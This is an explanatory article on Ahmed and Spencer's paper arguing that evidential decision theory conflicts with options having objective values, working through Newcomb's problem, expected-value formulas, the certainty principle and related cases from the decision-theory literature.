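# Ahmed and Spencer's "Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable"

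## What are objective value and evidential decision theory?

*Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, by Arif Ahmed and Jack Spencer, is a paper in decision theory, the branch of philosophy that studies which choices are rational for agents who may not know everything relevant. An option's objective value is the value it actually has, whatever the agent believes about it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the option with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. Ahmed and Spencer argue that if options have objective values, it should always be rationally permissible to choose an option that one is certain uniquely maximizes objective value. They also argue that this is not always permissible if EDT is true, so EDT is incompatible with options having objective values. The journal *Mind* published the paper online in October 2019 and in print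 in 2020, in volume 129, number 516, pages 1157–1192.

Ahmed and Spencer report that, given their result, one of them leans towards giving up objective values and the other towards giving up EDT. They take no side in the paper.

"Newcombizable" comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes of money. Roughly, a quantity is Newcombizable when an agent could be certain that one option uniquely maximizes it while EDT forbids that option. The paper argues that objective value conflicts with EDT. It does not argue that every rule based on objective value has a counterexample like Newcomb's problem, though the title might suggest this. Someone who already rejects EDT can accept the whole argument and still rank options by their objective value.

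### The parts of a decision

Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, sets out the formal framework that most of this debate relies on. An option is something the agent can choose to do, and choosing one rules out the others. A credence is her degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 to 1. An outcome fully describes the good and bad consequences that might follow from her choice, and its utility is a number that measures how desirable she finds it. In the examples below, only money matters, and a dollar counts as one unit of value.

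A dependency hypothesis is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her choice. An example from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019) helps show why such a detailed statement is needed. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist offers to make sure her windshield is unbroken when she returns if she pays him $10. If she doesn't pay, he will smash it, and a new one costs $1,000. She should clearly pay. But if she divides the possibilities into "the windshield ends up broken" and "the windshield ends up whole", she is $10 better off keeping her money in either case, so it seems she should refuse. This reasoning fails because whether the windshield ends up broken depends on what she does.

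Dependency hypotheses take this into account. According to one, the extortionist will smash the windshield if she refuses and spare it if she pays. According to another, he is bluffing and will spare it either way. Paying costs her $10 on both hypotheses, while refusing costs her $1,000 on the first and nothing on the second. An option a and a dependency hypothesis k together determine everything the agent cares about, so each pair has a single utility, u(ak).

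The actual value of an option a is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. Exactly one dependency hypothesis is true, and if that hypothesis is k, the actual value of a is u(ak). If the extortionist means what he says, refusing has an actual value of −1,000 and paying has an actual value of −10. These values don't depend on what the moviegoer thinks of him, which is why actual value is the standard candidate for objective value.

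The definition assumes that there is always a fact about what would have happened had the agent chosen differently. But if a bet is on a coin that nobody ends up tossing, it is not obvious that the bet would have won, or that it would have lost. Spencer and Wells acknowledge that if such facts are sometimes missing, an option the agent passes over may have no actual value. One could instead use an average weighted by objective chances, but they find it unclear whether this broader notion could serve the same philosophical purposes.

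### Two ways to average

An agent usually doesn't know which dependency hypothesis is true, so she can't simply read off the actual values. She has to average over the hypotheses, giving each one a weight. EDT and its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), weight them differently:

V(a) = Σₖ C(k | a) · u(ak)

U(a) = Σₖ C(k) · u(ak)

The agent should maximize V according to EDT and U according to CDT. Both formulas sum over all the dependency hypotheses. C(k) is the agent's current credence in k. C(k | a) is her credence in k conditional on choosing a, which is roughly how confident she would be in k if she learned that she was going to choose a.

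The utilities u(ak) are the same in both formulas. V and U are both estimates of an option's actual value. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, describes U as the agent's subjective expectation of an option's objective value. V is the same expectation, conditional on her choosing that option. So the two theories agree about what makes an outcome good, but disagree about whether the evidence a choice provides should affect the weights.

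Most of the time this makes no difference. Suppose the moviegoer is 90% confident that the threat is real. Paying has a U-value of −10, and refusing has a U-value of 0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 0, or −900. If her decision is not evidence about whether the man is bluffing, her conditional credences equal her unconditional ones, so the V-values equal the U-values and she should pay according to both theories. The theories can disagree only if her choice is evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true, even though it has no effect on which one is true.

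### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to the best-known case of this kind in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a reliable predictor forecast her choice, putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and leaving it empty if the forecast was that she would take both. She knows all of this.

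| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two columns are the two dependency hypotheses. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box, but what she does is very good evidence about it. Say the predictor is 99% reliable, so that conditional on either choice she is 99% confident that the predictor foresaw it. Then:

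V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Under EDT, she should therefore leave the $1,000, because taking one box has a far higher V-value. With these prizes, taking one box would still have the higher V-value if the predictor were much less reliable, as long as the reliability exceeded 50.05%.

U-values depend on the agent's present credence, p, that the million is in the opaque box. Taking only the opaque box has a U-value of 1,000,000p, and taking both has a U-value of 1,000,000p + 1,000. These values are 500,000 and 501,000 if p is 0.5, and 990,000 and 991,000 if p is 0.99. As Spencer and Wells show, the difference is 1,000 whatever her credences are, so under CDT she should always take both boxes.

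The informal case for taking both boxes is similar. The million is either in the box or not, and either way the agent gets $1,000 more by taking the transparent box as well. The informal case for taking one is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Nozick found that his friends and students split almost evenly, each half "thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Professional philosophers are also divided. Spencer's review of *Classical Philosophical Arguments*, a collection on Newcomb's problem that Ahmed edited, cites a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014. About 55% of respondents took a stand on the problem, and of those about 40% would take one box and 60% would take both.

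### What is best and what is rational

The problem that objective value poses for EDT also depends on a distinction between two senses of "ought". An agent objectively ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, including the ones she doesn't know. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, suggest thinking of the advice an omniscient being would give. What she rationally ought to do depends on her own credences and desires. Spencer, writing as a consequentialist (someone who holds that value and its realization are all that fundamentally matter), equates the objective "ought" with maximizing actual value. EDT and CDT are about the rational "ought", which he regards as much harder to characterize.

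Spencer uses a case called Boxes like Miners to show that what an agent objectively ought to do can differ from what she rationally ought to do. An agent must take exactly one of three opaque boxes. She knows that the middle box holds $9, and that one of the outer boxes holds $10 and the other holds nothing. She thinks the $10 is equally likely to be in either outer box. In fact it is in the right-hand box. The actual values of taking the left, middle and right boxes are 0, 9 and 10, so she objectively ought to take the right box. But she rationally ought to take the middle box, because each outer box has an expected value of only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. EDT and CDT agree about this, because taking an outer box is no evidence about where the $10 is.

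It is rational for the agent to take the middle box even though she is certain that another box holds more, because she can't tell which one it is. The case is named after an older one with higher stakes, which Muñoz and Spencer retell in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts as the water rises. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all of them, blocking the other drowns all of them, and if neither is blocked, ten die. A rescuer who thinks the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft should block neither, though she knows that an omniscient adviser would never recommend it.

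The two "oughts" differ here only because the agent is ignorant. If she learns that the $10 is in the right-hand box, her credence in the other hypothesis drops to zero. The right-hand box then has a V-value and a U-value of 10, and the rational choice is also the objectively best one. More generally, if an agent is certain of a single dependency hypothesis k, and stays certain of it conditional on each of her options, both formulas reduce to u(ak), the actual value. Schwarz makes this point in *One-boxing and objective consequentialism* and credits it to the philosopher David Lewis. EDT, like CDT, recommends the objectively best option to agents who know exactly what each option would bring about.

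Ahmed and Spencer look for a conflict between EDT and objective value in agents who are certain which option is best but may be quite uncertain how good it is. Agents who know everything relevant won't reveal a conflict. Agents like the one in Boxes like Miners are no help either, because their rational choice differs from the best choice on every theory.

Suppose that objective value is actual value. Then an agent is certain that an option is uniquely best when it has a higher utility than every alternative under every dependency hypothesis to which she gives any credence. Spencer calls this relation strict K-domination. No option in Boxes like Miners strictly K-dominates the others, since the left box is best under one hypothesis and the right box under the other. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes strictly K-dominates taking one. The agent may not know whether she is choosing between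 $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 or between nothing and $1,000, but she is certain that taking both is worth $1,000 more. EDT still forbids taking both, because the V-values depend on what her choice indicates about which situation she is in.

Schwarz uses Newcomb's problem to make this point against EDT. If the prizes are units of moral value and the agent cares only about that, she knows that she objectively ought to take both boxes, but according to EDT it is irrational for her to do so. Schwarz finds this unappealing, though not contradictory.

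Ahmed and Spencer examine three arguments that EDT and objective value are incompatible, and they reject two of them, including the one from Newcomb's problem. The reasoning above assumes that an option's value is determined by what choosing it would cause. In his review, Spencer writes that it remains to be seen whether a causal conception of actual value is defensible.

The agents in the paper are also certain, in the sense of having credence 1, which is stricter than knowing. Gallow points out that it can be rational to buy insurance even if you know you won't need it. Knowledge is compatible with a small probability of error, which is worth insuring against if the possible loss is large enough. So someone who merely knows that an option is best might have good reason to choose another. An agent who is certain doesn't have that reason, because she gives no credence to any possibility in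 which another option does as well.

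## How does the paper argue that the two are incompatible?

*Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable* considers three arguments for the incompatibility, from Newcomb's problem (sections 4 and 5), from a view called Expectationism (sections 6 and 7) and from Newcombizability (section 8). Ahmed and Spencer conclude that the first two fail "for instructive reasons" and that only the third succeeds. The detailed arguments below, including the explanations of why two of them fail, are reconstructed from the paper's abstract and related work, so the paper's own premises may differ.

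One of the paper's premises, which can be called the certainty principle, is that it is always permissible to choose an option one is certain is uniquely best. Someone who denies that options have objective values can accept this principle without giving anything up, because it only applies if there are such values.

This section assumes that the certainty principle is true, which the next section examines. To show the incompatibility, the paper needs an example of an agent who is certain that an option is best but whom EDT forbids to choose it.

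### The argument from Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem seems to involve such an agent, since EDT forbids her to take both boxes even though she appears certain that taking both is best. Evidentialists, who defend EDT, can dispute that she is certain of this.

If objective value is actual value, a short proof shows that the agent can be certain that taking both boxes has the higher objective value. Spencer and Wells call a state "causally act-independent" if the agent knows that she has no causal influence over whether it obtains. The contents of the opaque box are causally act-independent, unlike the condition of the moviegoer's windshield. They would therefore have been the same if she had chosen differently, so taking both boxes has the higher actual value whatever the opaque box contains.

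This proof depends on how one decides what would have happened. Spencer and Wells define actual value using "non-backtracking" conditionals, which hold the past fixed and change only the choice and its effects. But people sometimes reason in a backtracking way: "If she had taken only one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would have been there." Suppose an evidentialist defines objective value in this second way, and suppose for simplicity that the predictor never makes mistakes. The values are then as follows:

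| What the agent does | How one evaluates the other option | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Past held fixed | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Takes one box | Past allowed to differ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Takes both boxes | Past held fixed | 0 | 1,000 |
| Takes both boxes | Past allowed to differ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If the past is allowed to differ, taking one box is best whatever the agent does. She can be certain of this, and under EDT she should take one box. An evidentialist who accepts this conception of objective value can therefore also accept the certainty principle without facing a conflict in Newcomb's problem.

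Ahmed and Spencer reject the argument, probably because it shows at most that EDT conflicts with a causal conception of objective value, while their thesis is about objective value as such. This explanation would also fit Spencer's remark, in his review of Ahmed's collection, that the causal conception still needs a defence.

Schwarz gives a reason to think that the causal conception is the only serious one. When people ask what an agent objectively ought to do, they ask which act *would* lead to the best outcome if she chose it, not which act *will* lead to the best outcome if she chooses it. The second kind of claim depends on how much one knows. Someone who hasn't looked in the opaque box can reasonably say that if the agent takes only that box, she will be rich, but someone who has seen that it is empty can't. Since the objective "ought" is supposed to take account of all the facts, Schwarz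 concludes that it evaluates acts causally.

That is a good reason not to build objective value out of "will" conditionals. It counts less clearly against the backtracking conception, which also concerns what would have happened and merely lets more of the past vary. An evidentialist who defends that conception has to explain why the contents of a sealed box should vary with the choice, but she isn't confusing objective value with what somebody knows.

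### The argument from Expectationism

Averages offer another way to connect objective value to rational choice. Spencer and Wells report that many decision theorists, following Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey, think an option is permissible exactly when it maximizes expected value, meaning the agent's expectation of the option's actual value. Expectationism is presumably the general claim that, if options have objective values, the rational options are those with the highest expected objective value.

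The argument would then be that EDT tells agents to maximize something other than expected actual value. In Newcomb's problem, the agent is certain that taking both boxes has an actual value 1,000 higher than taking one, so its expected actual value should also be 1,000 higher. But its V-value is 979,000 lower. V therefore seems not to be an expectation of actual value, and EDT seems to conflict with Expectationism.

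The trouble with this argument is that V is an expectation of actual value too. Spencer and Wells point this out in a note. Write "av(a) = v" for the proposition that option a has actual value v. Then:

U(a) = Σᵥ v · C(av(a) = v)

V(a) = Σᵥ v · C(av(a) = v | a)

Both formulas multiply each value that the option might have by the agent's credence that it has that value, and add up the results.

An evidentialist can therefore accept Expectationism and say that the relevant expectation is conditional. If the argument requires an unconditional expectation, then, given that objective value is actual value, Expectationism is just CDT. Its incompatibility with EDT would then be unsurprising, and an evidentialist would have no reason to accept it as a premise. Spencer and Wells make a similar point about arguments for taking both boxes. People who would take one box typically reject the rule of maximizing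 U, so an argument that relies on that rule won't persuade them.

The two formulas do help to explain how EDT can forbid an option that is certain to be best. Suppose that an agent is certain that a has a higher actual value than b. Then U(a) must be higher than U(b), because the difference between them is her expectation of a quantity that she is certain is positive. V doesn't work like this, because it evaluates a on the supposition that she chooses a, and b on the supposition that she chooses b. Write E[x | a] for her expectation of x conditional on choosing a. A little algebra gives:

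V(a) − V(b) = E[av(a) − av(b) | a] + (E[av(b) | a] − E[av(b) | b])

The first term is how much better she expects a to be than b, supposing she chooses a. It is positive if she is certain that a is better. The part in parentheses measures how her estimate of b differs depending on which option she supposes she chooses. It can be negative, and its size has no limit.

In Newcomb's problem, a is taking both boxes and b is taking one. The first term is 1,000. If she supposes she takes both boxes, she expects taking one box to be worth 10,000, because there is a 1% chance that the predictor was wrong and the million is there. If she supposes she takes one box, she expects taking one box to be worth 990,000. The part in parentheses is therefore −980,000, and the total is −979,000.

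This algebra does not require values to be causal. The same equation holds for any conception of objective value on which the value of a chosen option is the utility the agent actually ends up with. Switching to the backtracking conception, as an evidentialist might, changes the numbers in Newcomb's problem, but there may be other decisions in which the part in parentheses again outweighs the first term.

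### The argument from Newcombizability

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can be certain that one option uniquely maximizes actual value, understood causally, even though EDT forbids that option. This makes actual value, so understood, Newcombizable. Ahmed and Spencer argue for the stronger claim that objective value is *always* Newcombizable. If they are right, an evidentialist can't avoid the conflict by adopting a different account of what makes options objectively good.

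There is a simple recipe for producing such conflicts. It is a reconstruction, and it relies on two facts. The first is that the V-value of an option depends only on what happens in possible worlds where the agent chooses it. (A possible world is a complete way things might be, including what the agent does.) If u(w) is the utility of world w, then:

V(a) = Σ_w C(w | a) · u(w)

The objective values of options the agent doesn't choose don't appear in this formula. The second fact is that objective value doesn't depend on what the agent believes. One can therefore start with some worlds, note which option is objectively better in each, and then consider an agent with any credences about which of those worlds is actual.

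Take two worlds. In World 1 the agent chooses a and ends up with a utility of 1,000. In World 2 she chooses b and ends up with 1,000,000. In both worlds, a has the higher objective value. These numbers would do:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen | a | b |
| Utility of the world | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Objective value of a | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Objective value of b | 0 | 1,000,000 |

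Now suppose the agent is certain that one of these worlds is actual but doesn't know which. She is certain that a is uniquely best, since it is best in both, so the certainty principle permits her to choose it. But if she chooses a, she must be in World 1, so V(a) is 1,000. If she chooses b, she must be in World 2, so V(b) is 1,000,000. EDT therefore requires her to choose b, whether she starts out thinking that World 1 is 1% likely or 99% likely.

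The exact values of the unchosen options don't matter, as long as b is worth less than 1,000 in World 1 and a is worth more than 1,000,000 in World 2. The agent does very well in World 2 but could have done slightly better, while in World 1 she does much worse but could not have done better.

The table uses the numbers from Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, but the recipe doesn't need a predictor. Suppose a lottery yesterday settled whether the agent has won $1,000,000. Today she can take a free $1,000 or leave it. A source she trusts completely tells her that either she will take the $1,000 and has lost the lottery, or she will leave it and has won. Nobody rigged the draw based on what she would do, and its match with her choice is a coincidence.

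In this case, the backtracking conception no longer helps the evidentialist. If the agent had chosen differently, the source might have told her something different, but there is no reason to think the lottery would have had a different result. Taking the free money is worth $1,000 more whether or not one lets the past vary. Under EDT, she should still leave it, because leaving it would be conclusive evidence that she had won a million dollars.

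The source doesn't have to be infallible, either. Suppose that, conditional on either choice, her credence in the lottery result the source paired with that choice is only 0.6. She is still certain that taking the money is better, because it is worth $1,000 more whichever way the draw went. But the V-value of leaving it is 600,000, and that of taking it is 1,000 + 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 401,000.

The recipe works even if people can't have credences about their own choices while they are deliberating. Some philosophers doubt that they can, though Spencer and Wells think they can. The recipe describes the agent as uncertain what she will do, but it only requires her to be certain of World 1 on the supposition that she chooses a, and certain of World 2 on the supposition that she chooses b. On either supposition, she is certain that a is best.

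The recipe applies to fewer theories than the argument from Newcomb's problem would have. Schwarz notes that the Newcomb argument would apply to every theory that recommends taking one box, including several that are not versions of EDT. The recipe uses EDT's own formula, so it may not apply to those other theories. For example, a theory that recommends taking one box because the predictor foresees the agent's choice might well recommend taking the free money in the lottery case, since nobody's forecast affected the draw.

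### What "always" can mean

The recipe requires a pair of worlds with the right pattern of objective values. Whether such a pair always exists depends on what could count as objective value.

In his own work, Spencer defines a quantity broadly, as roughly any rule that takes a decision problem and assigns a number to each option at each possible world. Some quantities in this sense, such as V, are not Newcombizable. An agent who knows her own credences and desires can't be certain that an option a uniquely maximizes V while EDT forbids a, because EDT only forbids options that fail to maximize V. But V isn't a candidate for objective value, because it depends on what the agent believes.

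A harder test is a quantity that doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the option she chooses has the utility of the actual world, and every other option has a fixed value, say 500,000. This artificial example was constructed for this report to test the word "always". In World 1, a is now worth 1,000 and b is worth 500,000. In World 2, a is worth 500,000 and b is worth 1,000,000. So b is best in both worlds, and EDT recommends b.

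Changing the utilities or the constant doesn't help. Suppose an agent has two options, a and b, gives some credence to choosing each, and is certain that a uniquely maximizes this quantity. In every world she gives credence to where she chooses a, the utility must be above the constant, since that is b's value there. In every such world where she chooses b, the utility must be below the constant, since that is a's value there. V(a) is therefore above the constant and V(b) is below it, so EDT recommends a. With three or more options, the agent can't be certain that a is uniquely best unless she is certain that she will choose it, because if she chooses b, a has the same value as every other unchosen option.

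The recipe fails for this quantity, so belief-independence alone doesn't guarantee that a quantity is Newcombizable. If objective value is always Newcombizable, something else must disqualify quantities like this one from being objective value. The paper's abstract doesn't state an assumption that does so, but it is easy to see why the artificial quantity is a poor candidate.

In Boxes like Miners, the left, middle and right boxes hold $0, $9 and $10. If the constant is 5 and the agent takes the middle box, that box has a value of 9 and the others have a value of 5, so the middle box is best. If she takes the right box instead, the right box is best. An omniscient adviser who used this quantity would approve of whichever of the two she was going to take, even though the right box holds a dollar more.

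The problem extends beyond this example. The two-world recipe fails for a conception of objective value only if the conception meets a strong condition. Whenever a is better than b in a world where the agent chooses a, and also in a world where she chooses b, the first world must have at least as much utility as the second. Suppose someone takes a free $10 bill, this is better than leaving it, and she ends the day with $1,000. The condition then implies that in any world where she leaves the bill and ends the day with more than $1,000, taking it would not have been better, even though the money was free.

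That is very hard to believe of anything that deserves to be called objective value. Whether it would have been better to pick up the bill should depend on what picking it up would have added. People can also make small mistakes on days when they are otherwise very lucky. If such mistakes are possible, and someone less lucky could get the same choice right, then there are two worlds of the kind the recipe requires.

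## Must it be permissible to choose what one is certain is best?

The certainty principle is weak. It permits an agent to choose an option when she is certain that it is better than all the others, but it doesn't require her to choose it, and it doesn't apply to agents who aren't sure which option is best. The argument of *Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* still depends on it. The two-world recipe produces a case in which EDT forbids an agent to choose what she is certain is best, and someone who thinks EDT is right to forbid this can keep both EDT and objective value.

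### Certainty about the ranking

EDT satisfies the principle when the agent knows exactly how much each option is worth. If the opaque box in Newcomb's problem were glass, for example, she could see whether the million was there, so her choice would no longer be evidence about it. Under EDT, she should then take both boxes, whether the glass box was full or empty.

For this reason, Schwarz argued in 2018 that a case against EDT needs an agent who knows which act is best but not how good it is. Her choice can then be evidence about how good the acts are without changing their ranking.

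The glass box also suggests an argument for the certainty principle. While the box is opaque, EDT forbids the agent to take both boxes. But she knows that if she looked inside, EDT would require her to take both, whatever she saw. In Boxes like Miners, the agent also passes over the option she would choose if she were better informed, but only because she doesn't know which outer box that is, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem knows she would take both. An evidentialist can reply that a choice should depend on the evidence one has, not on evidence one might have had. That is consistent, but the agent's present evidence already includes the fact that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

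### When objective value can guide a choice

Spencer and Wells give a more general defence, based on the idea that rational requirements must be able to guide the people they apply to. On the usual view, a quantity can guide choice if an agent's beliefs and desires settle which options maximize it. By this test, V and U can guide choice but actual value cannot. Spencer and Wells think a quantity can guide an agent on some occasions but not others.

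Ahmed and Spencer describe a firefighter who works out the U-value of entering a burning building through each of three doors, writes the results on a card, and loses it. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which was which, and she has no time to recalculate. Her beliefs and desires determine which door maximizes U, but she can't use U to guide her choice. She should use the middle door.

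Their alternative test is "stable access". An agent is in a position to know something if no obstacle blocks her from knowing it. She has access to a quantity if she is in a position to know, of some option, that it maximizes that quantity. Her access is stable if she would still be in a position to know this after updating her credences on the supposition that she chooses that option. Without the stability condition, she might know that an option is best only as long as she doesn't expect to choose it.

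A case called Unstable Boxes like Miners illustrates the problem. Four boxes are in a row. The two middle boxes hold $9 each, while one outer box holds $10 and the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the $10 in the outer-right box if he predicted that the agent would take either box on the left, and in the outer-left box if he predicted that she would take either box on the right. She expects to take the middle-left box, so she believes, correctly, that the outer-right box holds $10.

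Suppose, for example, that the predictor is 99% reliable about which side she will choose from, and that she is 99% confident that she will take the middle-left box and 1% confident that she will take the outer-right box. Her credence that the outer-right box holds $10 is then 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.98. But her credence conditional on taking that box is only 0.01. Spencer and Wells judge that she should take one of the middle boxes, even if she knows that the outer-right box is best.

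In Newcomb's problem, the agent's access to actual value is stable. She is in a position to know that taking both boxes is best, because her choice has no effect on what the opaque box contains. If she supposes that she will take both, she becomes confident that the opaque box is empty, but taking both is still worth $1,000 more than taking one. According to Spencer and Wells, agents with stable access to actual value are rationally required to maximize it, so she must take both boxes.

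This rule rests on a principle that they think evidentialists should accept too: if objective value, whatever it turns out to be, can guide an agent, then her permissible options are the ones that maximize it. When the objective "ought" offers guidance, the rational "ought" shouldn't contradict it. They conclude that someone who would take one box must deny that objective value is actual value. The two-world recipe makes that denial much less useful as a reply, because the recipe works for almost any plausible conception of objective value.

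### Can certainty be unstable?

The certainty principle has no stability condition, so Unstable Boxes like Miners might seem to be a counterexample to it. But it isn't one as described, because the agent there is only highly confident. Certainty is harder to undermine. Let p be the proposition that option a is uniquely best. If C(p) = 1 and C(a) > 0, then

C(p | a) = C(p and a) / C(a) = C(a) / C(a) = 1.

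So an agent who is certain that an option is best, and who gives some credence to choosing it, is still certain that it is best on the supposition that she chooses it.

This leaves agents who are certain they won't choose the option. Suppose the predictor is infallible and the agent is certain she will take the middle-left box. She is then certain that the outer-right box holds $10, and the certainty principle permits her to take it. But if she seriously considered taking it, she would have reason to expect it to be empty. Anyone troubled by this can restrict the principle to agents who give some credence to choosing each option. The restricted principle is enough for the argument against EDT, because the agent in the two-world recipe can meet this condition.

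It also matters that the principle is a permission. Spencer and Wells discuss a prohibition on which it is irrational to choose an option if you know that some identifiable alternative would have left you better off. Ahmed considers this the best basis for taking both boxes, but he rejects it, arguing that anyone who accepts it should also accept a version about sequences of choices, to which he offers a counterexample. Spencer and Wells reject it too, because they think that the agent who takes the middle-left box chooses rationally even though she knows that the outer-right box would have paid her a dollar more. The certainty principle doesn't imply this prohibition, so an objection to the prohibition isn't automatically an objection to the principle.

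### Causal decision theory satisfies the principle

If objective value is actual value, CDT satisfies the certainty principle. When an agent is certain that a is better than b, a has the higher U-value, because U(a) − U(b) = Σₖ C(k) · [u(ak) − u(bk)] and every difference with nonzero weight in this sum is positive. CDT therefore requires an agent to choose an option she is certain is best. This requirement is stronger than the certainty principle, and Spencer also accepts it, under the name K-Selection.

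The certainty principle is neutral between CDT and EDT until one specifies what objective value is, though an evidentialist might suspect that it merely restates CDT. CDT satisfies the principle only because of what actual value is. If objective value were instead the backtracking kind, which lets the past vary with the choice, an agent facing a perfect predictor would be certain that taking one box is best, and CDT would forbid her to do it.

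### Knowing what one ought to do

A similar principle concerns "oughts" instead of values: if an agent knows that she objectively ought to do something, then she rationally ought to do it. Muñoz and Spencer argue that this principle is false, using the case of the trapped miners. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuer objectively ought to block shaft A, and if they are in shaft B, she objectively ought to block shaft B. She can therefore be certain that she objectively ought to block a shaft. But she rationally ought to block neither, since she can't tell which shaft the miners are in.

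The argument assumes that if someone ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then she ought to do the other thing too. For example, if she ought to go to Paris, she ought to go to France. Some philosophers reject this because of cases like Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but would never write it if he accepted, so perhaps he ought not to accept. Muñoz and Spencer reply that the rescuer's case is different, because she would block the right shaft if she knew all the facts.

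Distinguishing knowledge from certainty doesn't answer them, because they stipulate that the rescuer is fully certain of what she knows. But the certainty principle is about the values of options, and the rescuer isn't certain that blocking a shaft has the highest value. Blocking a shaft might save 100 people or nobody, depending on which shaft she blocks. She also isn't certain that blocking shaft A is best, or that blocking shaft B is. The certainty principle therefore doesn't apply to her.

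Muñoz and Spencer accept the link between known "oughts" and rational choice when it is restricted to fully specific options, those an agent can't carry out in relevantly different ways. They note that this restricted link conflicts with EDT but not with CDT. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the boxes hold people to rescue instead of money, with ten in the transparent box and either 1,000 or nobody in the opaque one. The agent knows that saving the people in both boxes saves ten more lives, but according to EDT she should leave the ten behind.

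Ahmed and Spencer conclude that objective "oughts" have no special authority of their own and that objective value guides rational agents. This helps the certainty principle, which is already about value. But comparisons of value can mislead an agent too, as another of their cases shows. A hundred climbers are trapped in one of two caves, and the leader of a rescue team thinks each cave equally likely. If the team goes to the empty cave first, 50 climbers will die. Ten more will die if the team goes without snowmobiles, whichever cave it visits first, so it seems that the leader should send snowmobiles.

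Suppose that the leader has a record of picking the empty cave 90% of the time when she sends snowmobiles and 50% of the time when she doesn't, and that this is not due to chance. She can expect to save 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55 people with snowmobiles and 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 without them. Muñoz and Spencer judge that she should leave the snowmobiles behind, even though sending them would save more people whichever cave she picks.

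An evidentialist might compare this with leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but the leader chooses the cave herself, while the contents of the opaque box are already settled. The certainty principle doesn't require her to send the snowmobiles either. She has four complete plans, each combining a cave with a decision about snowmobiles, and she isn't certain that any one of them is best.

### Knowledge and certainty

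*Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* (Spencer 2021) defends a principle closer to the certainty principle. If an agent knows that she will choose an option, and knows that it is better than every alternative, then it is permissible for her to choose it. Spencer uses this principle against MaxRat, a decision rule that several philosophers have proposed as an improvement on CDT. For a choice between two options x and y, let R(x, y) be how much better the agent would expect x to be than y, conditional on choosing x. MaxRat requires x if R(x, y) is greater than R(y, x).

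In Gallow's retelling of the argument, the conflict arises in the case of Amelia, who must choose envelope a or envelope b. Her fairy godfather put $1 in a if he predicted that she would take a, and $2 in b if he predicted that she would take b, leaving the other envelope empty in each case. She is certain that he predicted correctly. R(a, b) is 1 and R(b, a) is 2, so MaxRat requires her to take b. But if she knows that she will take a, she can work out that a holds $1 and b holds nothing, so by Spencer's principle she may take a.

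Gallow accepts that MaxRat violates the principle. His 2024 reply is that CDT and Spencer's own theory violate it too. In his main example, Casey chooses between envelopes c and d after a prediction that he is certain was correct. He knows that he will take c, but his credence that he will is slightly below 1, at 1 − ε. The prize in d, if there is one, is $1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the decision looks like this:

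| | She predicted c (credence 0.99) | She predicted d (credence 0.01) | U-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take c | $1 | $0 | 0.99 |
| Take d | $0 | $100 | 1 |

Since Casey knows he will take c, he can deduce that c holds a dollar and d is empty. He therefore knows that c is better. But d has the higher U-value, so CDT forbids him to take c. Spencer's theory also requires d, because d would look even better if Casey supposed he would take it.

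One could object that Casey can't know what he will choose, perhaps because nobody can know this while still deliberating. Gallow disagrees, and adds that if the objection were right, Amelia couldn't know what she will choose either. Spencer's argument against MaxRat would then fail too.

Gallow finds another possible reply in a footnote where Spencer denies that an agent can know that x is better than y if y has the higher U-value. Gallow answers with an example. Suppose you know that Grant is 6 feet tall, and you are 99% sure that Emilia is 5 feet tall, but there is a 1% chance that a growth ray has made her 200 feet tall. Your mathematical expectation of her height is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 200, or 6.95 feet, which is more than Grant's height. If you can know that the ray didn't hit her, you can still know that Grant is taller. Gallow concludes that it can be irrational to choose an option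 one knows is best, such as declining insurance one knows one won't need.

Casey's case doesn't threaten the certainty principle, because the whole U-value of d comes from his 1% credence that it holds $100. If he were certain that c was better, that credence would be zero, and U would be 1 for c and 0 for d. Under CDT, he should then take c. A principle with any threshold below certainty would still face counterexamples like Casey's. If he were 99.9% confident that c was better, a prize of $1,000 in d would reverse the ranking again. A large enough finite prize can do this whenever his credence that d holds it is above zero, but not when it is zero.

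In another of Gallow's cases, Imogen chooses between envelopes i and j. If her godfather predicted that she would take i, he put nothing in i and $10 in j. If he predicted j, he put $2 in i and $1 in j. She is certain that he predicted correctly. If she knows that she will take j, she knows that i is better, but Spencer's theory still requires her to take j. Spencer accepts that such cases refute the principle that one may always choose what one knows is best, even when one doesn't expect to choose it. But Imogen can't be certain that i is best while giving any credence to taking it, because i is empty if she takes it. The restricted certainty principle therefore doesn't apply to her.

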